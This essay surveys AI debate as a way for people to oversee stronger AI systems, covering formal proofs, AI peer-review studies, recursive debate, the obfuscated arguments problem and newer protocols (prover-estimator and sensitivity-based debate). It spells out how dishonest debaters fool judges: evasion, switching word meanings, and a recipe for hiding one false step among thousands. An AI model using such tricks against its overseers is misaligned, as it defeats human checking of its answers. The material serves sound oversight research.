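Only the question about the statement required human mathematical judgement. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. A debater who wrote both the statement and the proof could do that. Suppose a debater offers to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and defines "correctly" to mean that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this definition. The checker would accept the proof,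 and a person would have to notice that the definition doesn't require the program to keep the items. With a sound checker, the judge does not need an opponent to expose an invalid proof, but an opponent could still point out a bad definition.

When KIberblick reported the certification, nobody had yet understood the proof, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but not why. A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions. The shorter version gives no stronger guarantee, but people have a better chance of following it.

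Claude found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and an AI system can find together, but it does not show what two AI debaters would find by themselves.

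### Long informal arguments

Most arguments in science, law and policy have no formal version. To check one, a judge has to assess each step, see whether the steps fit together and notice anything missing. A critic can reduce this work by pointing the judge to one doubtful step. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends this idea by proposing that when an answer is too hard to judge, people might judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. Its experiments with people support the idea that each of these tasks is easier than the one before.

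In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and others from three AI models, which could also inspect any code and extra files the authors had supplied.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
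|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones tended to be more important. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) also found more false alarms from AI in reviews of user interfaces. The false-positive rate was 17% to 18% for two AI models and between 0% and 14% for human inspectors. Some of the AI errors were guesses about faults that the screenshots could not show.

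About 26% of the AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study raised points that no human reviewer had, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. AI critics can therefore give experts valid points that other experts in the field did not raise. But those other experts may have been able to find them. The study used at most three human reviewers per paper, and on average one reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that another did, so an additional human reviewer would probably have raised new points too.

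The best AI criticisms made an informal argument easier to check. One AI reviewer objected that a method for simulating molecules could fail when some of its reference states became too similar. It quoted the relevant line of code and gave a counterexample, reporting that the code produced an error when run on such a case. A reader who doubted the objection could run the same test.

Without a test like that, even specialists may disagree about whether a criticism is right. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. But they considered most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure that is less affected when most ratings are the same, and it gave 0.82. Still, the scientists agreed much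 less about which criticisms were wrong than the 86% figure suggests.

Omissions are particularly hard to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted a statement that the authors had reported every measure and data exclusion. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had left out unfavourable results. A critic cannot quote a missing sentence, so both the critic and the judge have to know what should have been there.

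Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and a judge would have to sort the real problems from the rest. Running the same model three times found no further errors, but combining different models found many. This suggests that two debaters built from the same model may miss the same errors.

People also fail to make checks they could make, or don't act on the results. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in its output and objected to 10% of its correct output. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the system was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. In experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), seeing an AI's judgment, evidence and reasoning made people less accurate than unaided raters on the cases the AI got wrong.

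### New concepts

When an argument depends on an unfamiliar concept, the judge has to learn the concept, apply it to the case and have some reason to think it is sound. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game without studying human play. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player.

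Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes as it evaluates a position. Call these numbers z⁺ₜ at move t of the line of play AlphaZero prefers, and z⁻ₜ at the same move of a worse line. The researchers represented a concept as a sparse vector v, meaning one with few non-zero entries, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

The concept therefore scores the preferred line at least as highly as the worse one throughout. In other cases, they reversed this inequality to find what AlphaZero avoided.

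They then filtered the candidates, first by whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that initially agreed with the final program's choice of move less than 20% of the time, trained it on example positions, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that patterns in AlphaZero's own games captured better than patterns in human games did.

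Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
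| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. One grandmaster called AlphaZero's solution to another puzzle a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

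The scores suggest that experts can learn ideas from a machine that they had not found themselves, but the evidence is weak. The study had no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think players at this level are less likely to do this. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation across the 13 concepts gives at least 0.3 with this mix of gains and losses. The size of the improvement is therefore less certain than the paper implies.

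A debate judge would face a harder task than the grandmasters did. The grandmasters had spent their lives studying chess, and they learned from examples that Schut and colleagues had selected for being teachable, without verbal explanations. They also knew that AlphaZero was the stronger player, so they did not have to decide whether its ideas were sound. A debate judge would have to decide whether an argument was sound while an opponent disputed it.

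### Intuitions that resist argument

Some expert judgements come without steps that a judge can check. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that surprised Lee and the commentators. The move came with no argument, and people came to appreciate it by seeing how the game developed. For many questions that people might want to debate, no later outcome would show whether a judgement was good.

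Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to recognize flawed answers with their ability to write critiques that showed people the flaws. The models appeared to detect flaws that they did not explain in their critiques, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

A debater might be right but unable to explain why, while its opponent offers a plausible argument for the wrong answer. The judge could then consider how often the debater's unexplained answers have been right in the past. But that requires a record of similar questions with known answers, which people often lack for the questions they most need help with. If judges accepted unexplained answers without such a record, training would reward debaters for claiming intuitions that nobody could test.

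## How a long argument can hide an error from both debaters

A long informal argument becomes easier to check when a critic points the judge to one doubtful step. If that step is too large to judge, the critic can point to a doubtful step within it, and so on. Researchers call this recursive debate, and it works only if the critic knows which steps to point to.

### Recursive debate

Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. A recursive debate then goes as follows:

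1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims that would together establish it.
2. Bob picks the subclaim he thinks is false. If he thinks the subclaims are true but don't establish the claim, he can dispute that instead.
3. Alice splits the disputed subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob picks again.
4. Once a subclaim is small enough for the judge to decide directly, the judge rules on it. Whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

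Suppose Alice, a charity's treasurer, claims that the charity spent £1,204,300 last year. Her accounts rest on about 10,000 receipts, far more than the judge will read. Bob says the total is too high. Alice gives a figure for each month, and the judge confirms that the 12 figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one month must be wrong, and Bob picks March. Alice gives a figure for each day in March, and Bob picks the 14th. She lists that day's 28 receipts, and Bob says that a printing bill she entered as £480 was really £48. The judge looks at the bill and learns whether Bob's objection is right, after reading 71 figures and one receipt.

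The same method can work where there is nothing to add up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that has written a large change to a program. A critic objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step that relies on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the one documented. The judge only has to check which version is in use, without having to understand the program.

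### The 2019 experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how the rules changed as dishonest debaters found ways around them.

The team first tried questions about a text that the judge could not see, but settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics* because their concepts confuse the judge. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

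Free-form debates were unreliable, even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions by pretending not to understand them, then asked questions of their own. Some broke the problem down into statements that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

The team therefore introduced recursion. Each debater made two to four short claims, the other raised objections, and the next round was about one disputed objection. The judge decided the debate based on the final round. Recursion made it harder for debaters to change the subject but easier for them to shift the meaning of a term, because a short claim is often ambiguous out of context.

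In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub doesn't overflow because the ice and air together don't displace more. When the honest debater attacked either half of the argument, the dishonest debater used whichever meaning made that half true. The honest debater had too little space to explain the switch, and attempts to do so did not work reliably.

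The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't choose a meaning to avoid that attack. If the copy defines "the iceberg" as only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If the definition includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

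Developers can copy an AI debater but not a person, so the human debaters approximated the rule by replaying the debate from an earlier round whenever an opponent's answer surprised them. This required good faith on both sides.

The rules that the team eventually recommended for AI debaters also dealt with several other tricks, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list:

| Trick | Rule |
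|---|---|
| Making true claims that misleadingly suggest a false answer | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next subclaim costs part of a debater's score |
| Claiming more certainty than the evidence supports | Scores depend on the accuracy of stated probabilities, not just on who wins |

The last rule is needed because overconfidence usually helps a debater when only winning counts. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%.

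These experiments are good evidence that the tricks exist, but little evidence of how often they succeed. The team had given up large statistical comparisons and instead looked for a failure, changed the rules and tried again, mostly with its own members as debaters. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped, but expected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it.

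### An error that neither side can find

Cross-examination makes dishonest debaters commit to an argument. It doesn't help if they commit to one with an error that nobody can find.

The team came across this problem when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not identify the faulty step.

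The charity's accounts can have the same problem. Suppose Bob has not seen the receipts, but the charity's bank balance shows that Alice's total is £432 too high. He knows there is an error but not which month it is in. If he guesses July and the error is in March, every figure Alice gives for July will be correct. The receipt at the end of the debate will match her entry, and the judge will rule in her favour. With 10,000 receipts and one error, Bob has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it by guessing.

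In this case, Bob could show the judge the bank balance. Barnes and colleagues considered a similar reply in the pipe debate, where the point about perpetual motion might have been more convincing than the appeal to Bernoulli. But the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which recursive debate is meant to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In an obfuscated argument, a few of the many steps are false, which makes the conclusion wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the false steps.

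### The factoring example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a debate about whether a number is prime to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If x is an odd prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x always leaves a remainder of 1. When x is 10,403, the remainder is 9,296, so 10,403 is not prime. Their example uses the Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this idea.

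Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that 10,403 is prime. If it had factors other than 1 and itself, at least one would be no larger than its square root, which is just under 102. Alice therefore makes four subclaims:

- No number from 2 to 26 divides 10,403.
- No number from 27 to 51 divides it.
- No number from 52 to 76 divides it.
- No number from 77 to 101 divides it.

Only the last subclaim is false, because 10,403 = 101 × 103. If Bob picks any of the others, everything Alice then says about that range will be true, and she will win.

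Bob can factor 10,403 with a calculator, but Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. If Alice split the range into ten parts in each round, it would take about 308 rounds to reach a single number. If Bob guessed at random, he would have roughly one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of picking the right part every time. To do better, he would have to solve the factoring problem, while Alice can divide the range without knowing where the factors are.

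The judge in this example makes no mistakes, so an obfuscated argument can defeat even a perfect judge. Biased judges give dishonest debaters further opportunities. The example doesn't contradict the theorems about optimal play, because those assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and could find the factors.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for hiding an error. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She chooses another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two subclaims:

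1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F", is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. Bob knows that F is false, but unless he knows whether A is true, he can't tell which subclaim to attack. Alice can split both subclaims in the same way using new statements, leaving four subclaims, of which one is false. After ten levels of splitting, there are 1,024 subclaims and still only one error.

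In an ordinary debate, statement A would have to be relevant and sound like something an honest debater might say. Alice would look for a statement that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. If she repeats this often enough, she ends up either defending something true or collecting enough false assumptions to support her answer.

### Why "there is an error somewhere" is not enough

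Bob could truthfully tell the judge that Alice's argument must contain an error, although he can't say where. But if judges accepted this reply, a dishonest Bob could use it against any long, correct argument.

In the debate about RSA-2048, the honest debater has to show that the test for primes is reliable. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest debater argues that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test never wrongly reports that a number has factors. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these two claims must be wrong, without saying which. As the debaters split their arguments further, both sides look much the same to the judge. One debater says a step is correct, and the other says it is probably correct but has a small chance of being wrong.

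Checking a sample of steps doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing it, and would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model. If neither debater knows which step is false, the honest one may have to check them all, in which case recursion no longer reduces the work.

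A judge could refuse to trust any argument that might be obfuscated, which would keep out false conclusions but also true ones that depend on long arguments. Barnes, commenting in 2025 on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained that this had always been the concern. It is difficult to accept the honest arguments without also accepting dishonest ones.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that mathematicians can readily check the proof behind the test and would probably have found any error in it, but no one can make that claim about a list of ranges that might contain a factor.

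The researchers thought their physics problems were harder to deal with. Both the honest and the dishonest arguments were long and depended on every step being right. The researchers had expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 parts. For many of the smallest parts, the judge would have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Demanding so much confidence is probably unreasonable, but arguments this long require it. If a conclusion depends on 60 independent steps and each is 99% certain, it is only about 55% certain.

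One reader suggested that the debaters could argue about whether an argument was obfuscated. Someone replying under Barnes and Christiano's post agreed that this was the obvious next step, but pointed out that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and feeling that a certain approach makes things messy. The expert would find it hard to turn that feeling into an argument the judge could check.

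An argument may contain an error that Alice knows about and Bob doesn't. Irving thinks developers can largely prevent this by using similar models for both debaters and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given, though this may not work if Alice is a much stronger model. Making the debaters equal does not help with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater knows where the error is.

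### How long an argument can be

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion with an argument that people could follow one step at a time, however long the whole argument was, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can't reliably find errors, a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose any error that undermines the conclusion. The argument has to be either short or robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. For example, if a conclusion would fail only when at least 30 of its 100 supporting points were false, checking one point at random would find a false one at least 30% of the time when the conclusion failed.

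A developer can make many such checks during training, so an argument could still be too long for an unaided person to follow. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that the argument might have to be "small relative to the computation used during training". A developer with enough computing power to check every step would not need a complicated debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and an AI model trained to imitate a human judge could look for errors.

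This reduces the problems debate can solve from the complexity class PSPACE to the class MA, at least when the debaters are limited to polynomial time. For problems in MA, an untrusted helper gives the judge one written proof of polynomial length, and the judge checks it in polynomial time using random choices. The judge can still check a proof it could not have found, but can no longer rely on the debaters to explore an argument far too long to write down.

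Hidden errors are less of a problem in formal proofs, because a computer can check every step. They are a greater threat in science, law and policy, where people or models imitating people have to judge each step.

Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. They distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning in steps from knowledge gained by learning patterns from data. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. The expert uses concepts that make the problem much shorter, and trusts them partly from experience. An argument that avoids these concepts may be so long and unfamiliar that even the expert can't tell where it goes wrong.

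The main question is therefore whether an AI system's own concepts match the structure of arguments that people can follow. If they do, the system can quickly identify which part of an argument is false, but otherwise it may reach the right answer and still be unable to defend it in a debate. Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find errors, or finding reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without requiring it to justify each answer.

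### Whether AI debaters do this in practice

Most of the evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in practice comes from work with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debates may tend towards obfuscation in some settings.

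That evidence is limited. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors was told that nobody had tested this systematically. An argument that looked obfuscated to a small team might not have fooled a better physicist. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe would not work for every claim, and that honest debaters in the experiments could have won more often by using several independent lines of evidence. But AI systems might be better than people at constructing obfuscated arguments.

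A debater can also obfuscate without intending to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one enormous function. The code is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. If code like this won debates, training could encourage an AI system to write more of it.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) to debate questions from QuALITY under one of the newer sets of rules designed to limit obfuscation. One model split a claim about a story into subclaims, and the other estimated the probability that each was true. Neither model learned much. In the smallest version, the second model's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the first model hardly changed. A sample debate from a larger version contained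 subclaims that had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to this kind of training, but their models may have been too weak. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about obfuscation, because the debates were short and Guan and Hou neither planted hidden errors nor measured whether the debaters produced any. The debaters couldn't split claims coherently, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether capable debaters would split claims deceptively.

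Irving thinks that experiments since the original debate paper have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". One reason is that in debates about QuALITY stories, an honest debater who has the story can usually look up the passage that disproves a false claim, so an error that neither side can find is unlikely. To detect obfuscation, researchers would need questions that debaters can answer correctly even when they can't find the error in a long argument for the wrong answer. Irving hopes to build such datasets and run more experiments with people.

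Newer debate rules might reduce the problem before anyone has measured it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits earlier work with avoiding obfuscation for problems that debaters can break down in a sufficiently stable way. Barnes doubts that those earlier rules solve the original physics examples, and wants experiments that test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer with very high reliability. A small but statistically significant gain over a baseline would not be enough, because judges could do better on average and still fail on an occasional obfuscated argument.

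## Debate rules that keep errors findable

Alice can win with an obfuscated argument because Bob can't find the error in it, even though he knows there is one. Since 2023, researchers have proposed three changes to the rules. One requires Alice to write out her whole argument so that Bob can check every step. Another requires Bob only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The third lets Bob reject any argument that a few errors could overturn.

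### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from the problem of training an AI system to draft legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but no developer could pay lawyers to read every draft in full. Under their rules, the debaters do the reading:

1. Alice gives an answer and writes out every step of the argument for it.
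2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

This cross-examination technique lets a judge read very little, and the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater can win in time proportional to T log T, however much computing power the dishonest one has.

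For the charity's accounts, Alice would hand over all 10,000 receipts with her entries. Bob would compare every entry with its receipt, and the judge would look at the entry Bob disputes. Bob wouldn't have to guess which month contains the error. Alice also couldn't use the obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 is prime, because she would have to write a line for each of roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible factors.

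The debaters therefore do all the work that recursion was meant to save. The rules also apply only to problems where a person with enough time could have checked the full argument, so they don't help when an AI system reaches an answer in a way that nobody could write out.

People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also treat human judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of its methods. She has to state the probability, say 75%, that a randomly chosen person would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

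If Bob doesn't dispute the figure, the debate must continue by treating the study as either flawed or sound. If Alice chose which, she could pick one convenient outcome after another, as she could in the original proposal. Instead, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the study counts as flawed if the fractional part of their sum is at most 0.75. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3, which has a fractional part of 0.3, so the study counts as flawed. If either debater picks at random, the other can't steer the result.

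Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The proof therefore requires a fixed K such that if every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) illustrate this with a survey in the conference version of the paper. Changing a few of many yes-or-no answers hardly affects their average. But one changed answer can flip whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so K is very large for that question.

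The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, and it can still be large. To settle a disputed step, the judge takes 192d² × log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. If K is 1, that is about 20 million human answers, enough to measure a probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. These constants come from a proof about the worst case, and a practical version could probably use far fewer samples. The theorem therefore shows developers how the number of judgements grows, but gives them little idea of how many they would need in practice. When everyone would give the same answer to each question, one judgement is enough.

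The debaters also have to predict human answers very accurately, since Bob checks each step by working out what a person would say. The theorems assume that the human answers are correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when people get some of the questions wrong.

### Estimating where an error might be

Recursive debate is cheaper because the debaters expand only one branch of the argument. In prover-estimator debate, which they published in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion and give Bob an easier job:

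1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, and the debate continues from there.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgement settles the last subclaim.

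Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains the size of his error, and if she is wrong, she loses that amount. Bob gets the opposite. Before the last round, nobody knows the true answer, so Bob's error is the difference between his probability for a claim and the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. He therefore risks a loss if he changes his position between rounds.

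Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to pick the false one and would usually fail. Under these rules, he instead gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. Alice picks one and says 90% is too low. If a human then judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

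Bob can't win by doubting everything, though. If all ten subclaims were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time he said 90%.

Bob's probabilities protect him because Alice can't tell them from the truth. This property is called indistinguishability. Let x be the question, p Bob's probabilities, z the correct answers to the subclaims, and z′ a set of answers drawn at random according to p. For every test f that Alice could run, the averages over many questions must satisfy

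|E[f(x, z, p)] − E[f(x, z′, p)]| < δ.

A weather forecaster meets a similar standard if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain and nobody can predict which of those days will be wet.

To prove that Bob can meet this standard, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start him with equal probabilities for every possible set of answers. Whenever one of Alice's tests reveals a consistent error, they adjust the probabilities to reduce it. They show that this takes a limited number of adjustments, so Bob's final strategy needs only limited computation beyond Alice's. But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so a developer couldn't run the procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him.

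The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

In a code review, for example, Bob gives low probabilities to Alice's claims about the parts of a program where bugs seem likely, and Alice has to answer with tests. No single test has to be conclusive if the tests together make it likely that the code works. If Alice's code is so tangled that she can't find its faults either, she won't know which of Bob's doubts are unreasonable.

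An honest Alice needs a further condition, because Bob can hide a large lie by spreading it across many subclaims. Suppose her claim is true and depends on ten subclaims all being true. Bob says the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the claim, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, so Alice can gain very little by exposing him.

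Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Bob's error then can't shrink by more than a factor of ρ from one round to the next. The rules multiply the stakes by ρ each round, so Alice gains more by exposing Bob than she lost earlier. The 2025 version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Chen, Li and Xun, who found and fixed the error, joined the paper as authors.

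Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the rules are safe without stability, though they need it to be useful.

The main guarantee assumes a Stackelberg game, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. If both do this nearly as well as possible, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, so guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires an ε of 1%. At that value, with ρ = 4 and three rounds, the theorem requires that Alice's argument be unstable on at most one question in 25,600. The same limit applies to questions where she can't solve every subclaim. A developer would struggle to show that real questions meet these limits.

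The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may be rewarded for a wrong answer in a particular debate. That is acceptable in training, where rewards accumulate over many debates, but it gives less assurance to someone who needs the answer to one question. Bob's best reply also depends on Alice's strategy, so he has to keep adapting as she learns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

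### Rejecting arguments that a few errors could overturn

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen replaced Bob's probabilities with a random check. The rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* work as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim according to a rule that everyone accepted at the start, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses.
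3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 300 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 200 do. If the claim is false, at most 150 really do, so she must have misreported at least 50. Bob picks one of her 200 papers at random and has at least a 50/200 = 1/4 chance of catching a lie.

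Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. A single misreported paper would change the result, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. Under the new rules, Bob can win without finding that paper by pointing out that one error would overturn the conclusion.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Then

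ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 300 papers, overturning the majority takes at least 50 errors among the 200 papers Alice counts in favour. Each of the 200 gets a weight of 1/50, so ρ = 200/50 = 4. The same ρ measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

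| What makes the conclusion true | What Alice reports | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one round | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one subclaim | At least one is true | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| A majority | 90% are true | 2.25 | 44% | 11 |
| A majority | Two thirds are true | 4 | 25% | 64 |
| All ten subclaims | All ten are true | 10 | 10% | 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 | 50 are true | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
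| All 99 subclaims | All 99 are true | 99 | 1% | 970,299 |

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim is split into 99 subclaims over three rounds, a full check would cover qᵈ = 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the lowest level. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would give a 95% chance of exposing it.

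Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice, meaning it is her best choice whatever Bob does. If she answers correctly and her argument is sturdy enough, she wins every debate. Bob's random check works against every false argument Alice could make, so with enough repetitions he almost always wins when she is wrong. Neither player has to predict the other, which should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average.

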